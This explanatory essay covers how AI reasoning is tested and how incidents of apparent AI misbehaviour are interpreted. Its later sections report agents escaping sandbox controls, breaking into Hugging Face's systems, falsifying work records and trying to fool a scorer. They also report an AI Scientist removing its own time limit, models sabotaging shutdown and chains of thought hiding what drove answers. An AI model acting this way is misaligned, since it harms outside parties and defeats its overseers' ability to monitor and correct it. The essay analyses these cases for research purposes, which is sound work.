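|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Less than one in a trillion |

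A careful clerk who made one mistake in every thousand moves would "collapse" in the same way, but nobody would conclude that the clerk couldn't reason.

But a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results either. With eight discs, the first wrong move came at around move 40. A model that made a mistake about once every 40 moves would solve the five-disc puzzle less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also went wrong before move 50 with twelve discs, though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. It seems to have become less reliable as the puzzle grew, even in its early moves.

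### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen replied that the collapse came mainly from the way Apple had designed the tests. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, with most of the writing.)

The clearest mistake was in River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple had therefore marked models as failing at impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism, and *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only the Tower of Hanoi because it has a solution at every size. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the cases with six or more pairs, but they point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, when the solution takes only 11 moves. They suspect the models had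 seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training, and that familiarity with a puzzle matters more than how much computation it needs.

Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. A model needs about 10 tokens to write a move, so a complete answer for fifteen discs would take about 328,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. But ten discs need only about 10,000 tokens, and most models failed before they reached nine. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models often stop before reaching the limit, quoting one that did so "to avoid making this too long". That could explain an unfinished list, but not an error at move 40. Apple's revised paper leaves out towers with more than twelve discs.

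Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that would print the moves for fifteen discs. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. They evidently had the method available, but they may have recalled it, since the program is a standard exercise and probably appears in their training data. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether models could carry out the steps themselves, just as a teacher might ask students to solve an integral by hand even though software could do it.

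Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different things. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can keep track of a long series of changes in its chain of thought should forbid it from using programs. The result with tools usually matters more for a threshold of concern, because people will give the system tools when they use it.

Newer models may also fail suddenly as puzzles get harder. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, three of them from Apple's set. They report sudden falls in accuracy, often of more than 50%. They argue that with genuine reasoning, accuracy would decline gradually, but their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, used for the table above, predicts a sharp fall from a small, steady error rate.

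### Blocks under other names

Renaming the pieces of a puzzle shouldn't matter to someone reasoning from its rules. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues used this idea in PlanBench, a set of planning problems they introduced in 2022. In the ordinary block-stacking prompt, which *ARBOR* (2026) reproduces, the model can hold one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. In the renamed version, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "put down" becomes "succumb", but the rules stay the same. In tests Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the renamed ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the renamed ones.

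The renamed problems are no longer hard for the better models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster models, solved an average of 97% of problems across four PlanBench sets, including renamed block-stacking, with little variation between sets. Results still differ between models. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the paper's method, which uses AI agents and a formal planning language.

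PlanBench's block problems are also small, with at most five blocks and 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, now includes results for models from 2026 on much harder problems. Its 360 new tasks come from eight types of problem used in an international planning competition, and the largest block-stacking tasks have 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In a second version of each task, random strings replaced all the names. The table also gives the result for Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won one track of the 2023 competition.

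| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Recognising old puzzles cannot explain much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the tasks with random names. Its chain of thought shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzle types, including block-stacking, from their structure alone. But renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by only seven among those four types, and by the same number among the other four.

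Some of the plans were also very long. GPT-5 solved a lift-scheduling problem with a correct plan of 1,729 steps, more than a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi needs. Language models did particularly well on problems like this, where the same actions repeat. The conventional planners still use far less computing power, since they run on a single processor and often finish within seconds.

These results show that a model can produce a working plan, which is what matters for many purposes, but not whether it represented the outcome before choosing the first step, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit".

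### A model that predicts orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to many other problems:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns something like this law.

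Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model had to predict a planet's next position from its past ones. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Whether it had learned a world model is a separate question. Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a set of possible states and a rule φ that assigns a state to each input x. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. A new task fits the world model if its correct answer y depends only on the state:

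y = g(φ(x))

Force is an example, because anyone who knows the state can calculate it. A system that has learned the world model should therefore learn such a task from a few examples. It should treat inputs with the same state alike and usually distinguish between inputs with different states.

The transformer did neither reliably. Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then repeated this with thousands of simulated solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true states recovered Newton's law every time, so the test was possible to pass.

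The odd formulas don't show that the model contained such laws, because the search program could use only a few operations, including sines and cosines, and it will find some formula for any set of bad predictions. The stronger evidence is that the transformer's errors followed no single rule. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaved as if it had learned different shortcuts for different tasks.

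They found something similar in the board game Othello. Models trained on records of games chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The model had kept enough information to choose legal moves but had lost some that other tasks would need.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller test on three general-purpose reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force, without being told that these were forces, and had to fill in the missing values. Most of the results were poor. Models like these can state Newton's law when asked, so they probably had trouble seeing that it applied.

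Less than a year later, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, traced the transformer's failure partly to the format of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the model had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and it never learned the bins' positions well enough to calculate distances accurately. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to make the model tolerate its own small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian force.

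Transformers can therefore learn something Newtonian from orbits. But Liu and colleagues chose the restriction because they knew that, in Newton's physics, the next position depends only on the immediate past. Their simplified orbits also had one planet and a sun whose mass never changed, so the model didn't have to learn how force depends on mass.

### Centaur and its instructions

Models that predict people's choices raise the same problem as models that predict the motion of planets. In July 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described in Nature a language model called Centaur, which predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. They made it by further training Meta's language model Llama on written records of 160 experiments with more than 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did, and it also predicted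 choices in some new experiments. Binz and colleagues suggested that a single model might capture many aspects of human cognition.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), a study from Zhejiang University, tested whether Centaur needed to know what the experiments were about. It took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the text in three ways: removing the instructions, removing everything except the choices, or replacing the instructions with an order to always answer J. Each prediction's score was −ln(p), where p is the probability Centaur gave to the person's actual choice. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.22 and one of 0.5 scores 0.69, so lower is better.

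Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two when it was given only the choices. When told to answer J, it kept predicting what people would normally choose. The researchers conclude that it relies on statistical patterns in the choices, such as whether people tend to repeat an answer or switch, and does not truly understand the instructions.

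The first half of that conclusion is well supported. If Centaur can beat the psychological models without knowing the task, beating them is poor evidence that it captures how people think about the task. The second half goes too far. Under the misleading instruction, the text still showed the participant's earlier choices, which were not all J. A person predicting that participant's next choice would also be right to ignore the instruction. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original instructions than in any altered condition, so it was using them to some extent. A fairer test would be to give new instructions to both Centaur and a group of people, and check whether Centaur's predictions change in the same way as the people's choices.

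### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer program could pass every test of this kind and still understand nothing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the rules to match symbols by their shapes and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any of them. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concluded that running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

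According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like a single processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think this answer assumes what it is meant to prove. Searle's brain might then run two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and asking the first would not reveal what the second understands.

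Block's look-up machine shows only that stored replies are not intelligence, while Searle's argument covers any program, however sophisticated. Searle also assumes that the program's answers are perfect, so a model's performance can't support or refute his argument. This applies to the puzzle results, PlanBench and the Centaur critique. Shojaee and colleagues cite the Chinese room to explain why they didn't allow tools, since a system might use tools well without understanding. But Searle would make the same objection to a model that solved every puzzle in its own chain of thought.

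The orbit study has some bearing on the systems reply. If understanding depends on how a whole system is organised, a system that applies a different rule of gravity to each batch of planets is a poor candidate for it. Experiments that change a model's internal representations, like those on rhyme, are relevant because they also test how the system is organised. This evidence would not have persuaded Searle, who thought that no program was organised in the right way.

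Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that current models do understand. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest, a model has an internal feature that connects the many ways a thing can appear. At the next, it keeps track of facts about the world as they change, such as the position in a board game. At the highest, it replaces memorised cases with a compact rule that generates them, as some small networks do when they learn arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz find evidence of all three, but they add that models run these mechanisms alongside cruder shortcuts, so their understanding differs from ours.

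Distinguishing levels of understanding is more useful than giving a single verdict, because experiments can test each level separately. The middle level can be hard to establish, as the Othello results show. Researchers have found the board encoded inside Othello models, but Vafa and colleagues found that the models made little use of it when learning a new task. Someone who thinks understanding means having the information could say these models understand the board, while someone who expects them to apply it elsewhere would disagree.

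### Whether the "thinking" text produces the answer

A reasoning model's chain of thought, which companies often label "thinking", can leave out things that influenced the model's answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning would mention the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

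Lindsey and colleagues found a similar omission by examining a model's internal features, as they had with the carrot couplet. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out, and told it that a person had got 4. Haiku wrote out what looked like a calculation, but its internal features showed that it had started from the 4 and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would produce it.

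In both experiments, the model could produce an answer without the written steps. When a task is too long for that, the model has to work out part of the answer in the text. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish text used to justify an answer from text used to compute it. They found that the written steps revealed much more when the model needed them to complete the task.

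The puzzle and planning studies fit this distinction. In Apple's study, reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty than versions without a long chain of thought, so the extra text, or at least the computation that came with it, helped. On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote down the correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones, which made much of its text unnecessary. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more when random strings replaced the names in the planning problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Its text also described a recognisable strategy of putting all the blocks on the table and then building the new stacks.

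Utsho and colleagues found in 2026 that longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy on their puzzles, and that models could contradict their own earlier steps and still finish with a confident answer. A plan stated in a chain of thought is still worth taking seriously as evidence, particularly on a task that needs many steps. The absence of a stated motive is much weaker evidence, because a chain of thought can leave out what determined the model's answer.

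### How quickly the verdicts date

When a model fails a transfer test, the result applies only to that model, with the training and prompt it had. Researchers often generalize it to all language models, and such claims have not held up well. For example, Valmeekam and colleagues titled their 2022 paper *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. The number of competition problems that OpenAI's models could solve rose from 20 to 205 between the release of GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August.

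The finding that language models fail at block-stacking problems is out of date for at least some models. In July 2026, *Search, Fail, Recover* still described standard language models as failing reliably "beyond a few blocks", even when prompted to write out their reasoning, and cited work from 2023 and 2024. That may still be true of models without special training in reasoning. But by then Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 34 of the 45 block-stacking problems set by Corrêa and colleagues, compared with 29 for the best conventional planner.

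Passing a transfer test is also limited evidence of understanding. Scorpion Maidu solves the same problems whatever the names are, because it only manipulates symbols, and nobody thinks it understands blocks. A language model that passes the same test does not depend on familiar words, but it could still depend on a familiar structure, or fail when someone changes the goal instead of the names.

Failures remain useful evidence if researchers record the model, the date, the size of the problem and the tools the model could use. Apple found that certain models in early 2025 made wrong moves about 40 steps into an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, and this is still true of those models. The broader claim that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier needs new evidence with each generation. If a company had concluded from PlanBench in mid-2024 that its models needed no safeguards against skilled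 planning, it would have had to reconsider within months, when o1-preview solved half of the renamed problems.

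## Two incidents described as an AI trying to do something

In 2024, an AI system that wrote research papers altered a time limit in its own code. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (language models that use tools to work through long tasks) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Commentators used the word "rogue" for both. Saying that a system went rogue, or tried to escape its limits, implies it had a motive, and the evidence for a motive differed greatly between the two cases.

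### The AI Scientist's time limit

The Japanese startup Sakana and its academic collaborators built the "AI Scientist" to do computer science research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, people gave the system a computer program, and it proposed improvements, tested them with a coding tool and wrote up the results as a paper. The researchers also set a time limit. When the system could not finish a good paper in time, it edited the code to remove the limit.

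The alarmed reading is that the system wanted more time, recognised the limit as an obstacle and hacked itself to remove it. AI safety researchers had long warned that a system with almost any goal might try to gain resources and remove restrictions, because both are useful for most goals.

Jimmy Koppel, a critic who examined the system closely, gave a simpler explanation. The coding tool sends a language model an error message with a request for a fix. The program ran too long and produced a timeout error, so the model fixed the error by removing the timeout. Nobody had tried to stop the system from changing its own code. The same process would have corrected a misspelled file name, which nobody would have described as an attempt to escape. Koppel's reading follows Morgan's canon, the rule against assuming a higher mental process when a lower one is enough to explain the behavior.

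Astral Codex Ten accepts Koppel's account but raises a concern about such explanations. Testers checking the safety of OpenAI's model o1 asked it to get into a protected file that they had accidentally made unreachable. The model reached it through a badly configured part of the test computer. OpenAI called this benign, while noting that it had elements of power seeking. People can explain away each such case, so the concern is that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". AI systems might then regularly break out of their computers while everyone treated this as routine work for the security team.

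### The break-in at Hugging Face

The 2026 incident began during ExploitGym, an OpenAI test of hacking ability in which an AI system has to attack a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models got around the controls separating them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a 37-page technical report in August, and that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour on the same day.

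METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, but with its safeguards against hacking switched off for the test.

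In METR's view, the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about an automated scorer that they believed would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the required way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it, but they then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026) in July, said instead that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for solutions to the test. Fortune also reported that OpenAI saw no malicious intent.

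They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

METR examined the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Most had several reasons, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for around 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for around 30%, although METR says the two were often hard to tell apart.

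These numbers are less reliable than they look. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more text than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives and had no time to check its work carefully. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The sequence of events is better evidence because it does not depend on how anyone classified the agents' reasoning. Agents that were trying only to get the correct answers had little reason to continue once they could produce them.

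Many of the agents also wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what they did. When one agent asked the others whether it should email a real researcher to request data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation. But METR found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a person, and none did.

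### What went wrong in the ape-language studies

A year before the break-in, *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised how researchers study AI "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people do not want. The paper argued that this research was repeating mistakes made by psychologists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s.

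The ape studies seemed to go well at first. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe much like a child, and she learned 132 signs from American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", apparently combining two words to describe something new. Francine Patterson taught a gorilla called Koko more than 1,000 signs and said in 1978 that language was no longer exclusive to humans.

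Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. Unlike the other researchers, he documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim with the signs they expected, much as people had cued Clever Hans. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, but it repeated "give", "orange", "eat", "me" and "you" with no grammatical structure. Nim may have learned only that he would get food if he kept signing. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his analysis in 1979.

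Summerfield and colleagues blame excitement about the idea, the researchers' attachment to their animals and ambitions, their reliance on anecdotes, and the lack of agreed criteria for language. Washoe's "water bird" shows why the last two matter. Without a record of all her combinations, nobody could tell how often she would have produced a fitting one by chance. She might also have been naming the water and then the bird.

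They find similar problems in work on AI. In one famous story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired an online worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and had to operate it for the model. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and presented the results as evidence that models might hide their abilities, but the models could simply have been following instructions.

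Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a sinister story can make ordinary behaviour look like scheming. If researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and then tell it to shut itself down, it may waver between the two instructions. A model may waver in the same way if it is told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better, but nobody would find that alarming.

This critique applies well to the AI Scientist incident. People drew a large conclusion from one vivid episode without a count of how often such edits happened, and they paid little attention to the ordinary explanation. The Hugging Face incident is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because nobody invented a story to tempt the agents and the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. METR estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message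 board.

However, the investigators had no control group. They studied only agents that had used the message board, so they could not measure how often an agent with a solvable task would have joined the attack. Following instructions also partly explains why agents joined. Agents assigned work to one another, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. But only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining.

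### Three levels of evidence

Counting what agents did cannot by itself establish why they did it. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of claim that studies of AI "deception" or "self-preservation" often conflate, and explain what each requires.

| Level | What it establishes | Evidence required | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | What the model does | How often a defined behaviour occurs in a stated setting, under a stated scoring method | Monitoring, further investigation, public disclosure |
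| Functional | What the behaviour causes | The same safety-relevant effect across reasonable changes in wording, users and setting | Restrictions on deployment, outside regulation |
| Causal-mechanistic | Why it happens | Experiments that change the suspected cause and test other explanations | Safety arguments that must hold in new conditions |

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, shows the difference between the first two levels. Counting how often a model endorses a user's false belief gives behavioural evidence. Showing that users then hold the belief more firmly would give functional evidence, but this normally requires testing real people. For the causal level, Gupta and colleagues cite researchers who found a pattern in models' internal activity that seemed to control whether the models refused harmful requests. Removing the pattern stopped the refusals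 and barely affected the models' general abilities.

A study need not meet the levels in order. Researchers can establish the cause of a narrow behaviour without showing that the behaviour harms anyone. The evidence needed for a decision also depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse.

Even the behavioural level is harder to establish than it seems. Gupta and colleagues showed this for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually have a second language model, the judge, score each answer, and count those beyond a cut-off as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers in several ways, changing the judge and whether a score exactly on the cut-off counted. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Under a limit of 10%, whether the model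 passed would have depended on the scoring method.

They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular opinions about art and style. The judge still classed 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A similar rate in a model trained on harmful material would be weak evidence that the harmful content caused it, because any unusual training might produce that rate.

### Precaution and useful words

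One reply to demands for better evidence is that some dangers are too serious to wait for it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that opponents of regulation used calls for more evidence to delay action on tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. One investigator of the break-in, writing in a personal capacity, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Planned Obsolescence).

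Simple arithmetic supports acting early in some cases. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a loss L that has probability p, and costs C. It is worth buying if

p × L > C

If the loss would be $100 million and the safeguard costs $2 million, any probability of loss above 2% justifies the safeguard, so a company could be right to pay for it even if it thinks the danger is very unlikely.

The calculation also shows why exaggeration is harmful. If the true probability is 5%, a measure costing $80 million would not be worth buying, but it would seem worthwhile to policymakers if researchers had told them the probability was 90%. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but object to presenting that evidence as settled. Summerfield and colleagues similarly warn against judging evidence by how much is at stake. Both positions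 are compatible with precaution, provided that people estimate the probability honestly before deciding what to do.

Rigour can still take time. Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison with apes is weak on this point because AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months. A study with every possible control might describe a model that nobody uses any more. They accept that researchers should sometimes publish early, but think the field favours speed too much.

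Another reply is that mental words are useful. The word "deception" helps researchers know what to look for before they have a precise definition, and helps policymakers grasp the risk quickly. Gupta and colleagues would keep such words if each study defined them. A study might define deception as a model making false statements that increase its reward when it has access to the correct information.

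In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, investigators asked whether the agents had taken steps to conceal their actions. The everyday word "conceal" led them to search for falsified records, which they found in about 7% of the transcripts. The ones they noticed were small, obvious tests. They also asked whom the agents wanted to deceive, which the word "conceal" leaves open, and found that the agents' reasoning was almost always about automated checks and very rarely about people.

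### The intentional stance

Dennett's intentional stance is a middle position between taking a motive literally and refusing to mention one. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of nature, as when someone predicts that a dropped cup will fall. The design stance uses what a thing is built to do, so a person can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. Someone taking the intentional stance works out what the system would believe in its situation and what it wants, then predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given both.

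On this view, attributing a motive is justified when it reliably predicts behaviour that simpler descriptions don't. Saying that the chess program "wants" to protect its queen helps to predict its moves, whereas saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that physics doesn't.

Summerfield and colleagues use Dennett's term more critically, to mean people's tendency to see beliefs and desires in anything that behaves a little like a person. That tendency misled the ape researchers. Attributing a motive becomes a useful method when someone writes down what behaviour they would expect from it and then checks, because the expectation can turn out to be wrong.

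The check can be applied to an experiment, discussed by Gupta and colleagues, in which some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The researchers described this as self-preservation. If that is right, clearer instructions to allow the shutdown should make little difference, whereas they should help if the model is trying to finish its task and has misunderstood its orders. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task. The second explanation therefore fits the evidence better, though it still attributes a motive to the model.

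The design stance is enough to explain what the AI Scientist did, because a tool built to fix errors will remove a time limit that causes one. "It wanted more time" would be a better description only if it predicted something else, such as the system looking for extra time when no error had appeared, and Astral Codex Ten reports nothing like that.

The Hugging Face agents' behavior is much harder to predict without attributing a motive to them. They tried to replace their tasks with easier ones, falsify the records of their work and interfere with the scoring. When an opportunity arose at Hugging Face, hundreds dropped other projects to pursue it. All of these actions make sense together if the agents were trying to get past the scorer.

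However, correctly predicting a system's behavior does not reveal the mechanism that produces it, as Block argued about conversation. Two systems that seem to share a motive might still behave differently in untested conditions.

### What each incident justified

The evidence about the AI Scientist is weak even as behavioural evidence, because it is an anecdote with no figure for how often the system behaved this way. Astral Codex Ten describes no harm to anyone outside the project. Koppel's account of the cause is convincing because it relies on how the coding tool was known to work, but establishing the cause would require an experiment, such as hiding the error message and checking whether the system still changed the limit. The incident justified a closer look and the simple precaution of putting the time limit where the system could not edit it.

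The Hugging Face incident provides strong behavioural evidence. The agents got into another company's systems and obtained private data. Hugging Face had to lock them out whatever their motive, just as it would have had to stop a computer worm, which has no motive. This warranted serious concern, and justified restrictions on running such agents, before anyone had settled why they did it. A threshold based on capability, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, likewise does not depend on a model's motives.

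A single incident does not strictly meet the functional standard, which requires the effect to recur across different settings, but this one was not entirely isolated. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report says that OpenAI's agents also accessed other outside systems, and that the company had missed or failed to act on earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

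The incident happened during internal research, where OpenAI had weakened its safeguards and run a model that the public could not use. This limits what we can conclude about public products. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the guardrails it uses for released models would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the case for restrictions is strongest for internal research.

### Why the motive still mattered

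Hugging Face could stop the attack without knowing why it had happened, but OpenAI needed to know how to prevent another. Different explanations lead to different expectations about the next test, and to different remedies:

| Why the agents attacked | What to expect next time | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| To find the answers | They stop once they have the answers | Keep solutions where agents cannot reach them |
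| To fool the scorer | They continue even with the answers, and target anything that might reveal how scoring works | Remove impossible tasks, protect the scorer, and stop rewarding cheating in training |
| To follow or help other agents | They join whatever project the group is pursuing | Keep agents apart, and train them to refuse harmful requests from one another |

If OpenAI had accepted the July explanation and only hidden the solutions, it would have hidden what the agents could already produce themselves. METR's findings support the scorer explanation most strongly, but the agents' interest in helping one another suggests isolating them matters too.

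None of the explanations covers how the agents came to behave this way. METR's evidence about motive comes mainly from the agents' chains of thought, which are more trustworthy on long tasks like these but can still be incomplete. OpenAI deactivated the main model after the incident, so the investigators could not test their explanation by checking whether its agents would have left Hugging Face alone if their tasks had been solvable or if someone had told them how the scoring worked.

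The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether a company's planned remedies would address the cause. OpenAI plans changes to training, tighter network security and monitoring of chains of thought. The security measures could work even if OpenAI is wrong about the motive, but the changes to training would be more likely to fail, because they have to target whatever produced the behaviour.

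## General intelligence as a forecasting target

The most common target of AI forecasts is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do most of the mental work people do. If governments and companies knew when AGI would arrive, they would know how long they have to prepare, but recent forecasts range from 2028 to 2098. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they have also been answering different questions.

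### Every task or every occupation

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a round with 2,778 respondents. The survey used two versions of a question about when machines would outperform people at everything, and gave each version to different participants.

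One version was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labour", which arrives when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it, and to ignore advantages that come from simply being human, as in jury service.

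*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) turned each person's answers to a 2023 survey into a probability curve and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

These dates are hard to reconcile. Let Tᵢ be the first year in which machines can do task i better and more cheaply than people. High-level machine intelligence requires every task, so it arrives when machines master the last one:

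T(high-level machine intelligence) = the largest Tᵢ among all tasks

If occupations consist of tasks, full automation requires only the tasks that belong to some occupation:

T(full automation) = the largest Tᵢ among tasks in occupations ≤ T(high-level machine intelligence)

A consistent forecaster would therefore expect full automation in the same year or earlier, but the respondents put it 69 years later. The first definition covers "every task", which includes the parts of a job that might seem to be more than tasks, such as a surgeon deciding what to do next or noticing when something is going wrong.

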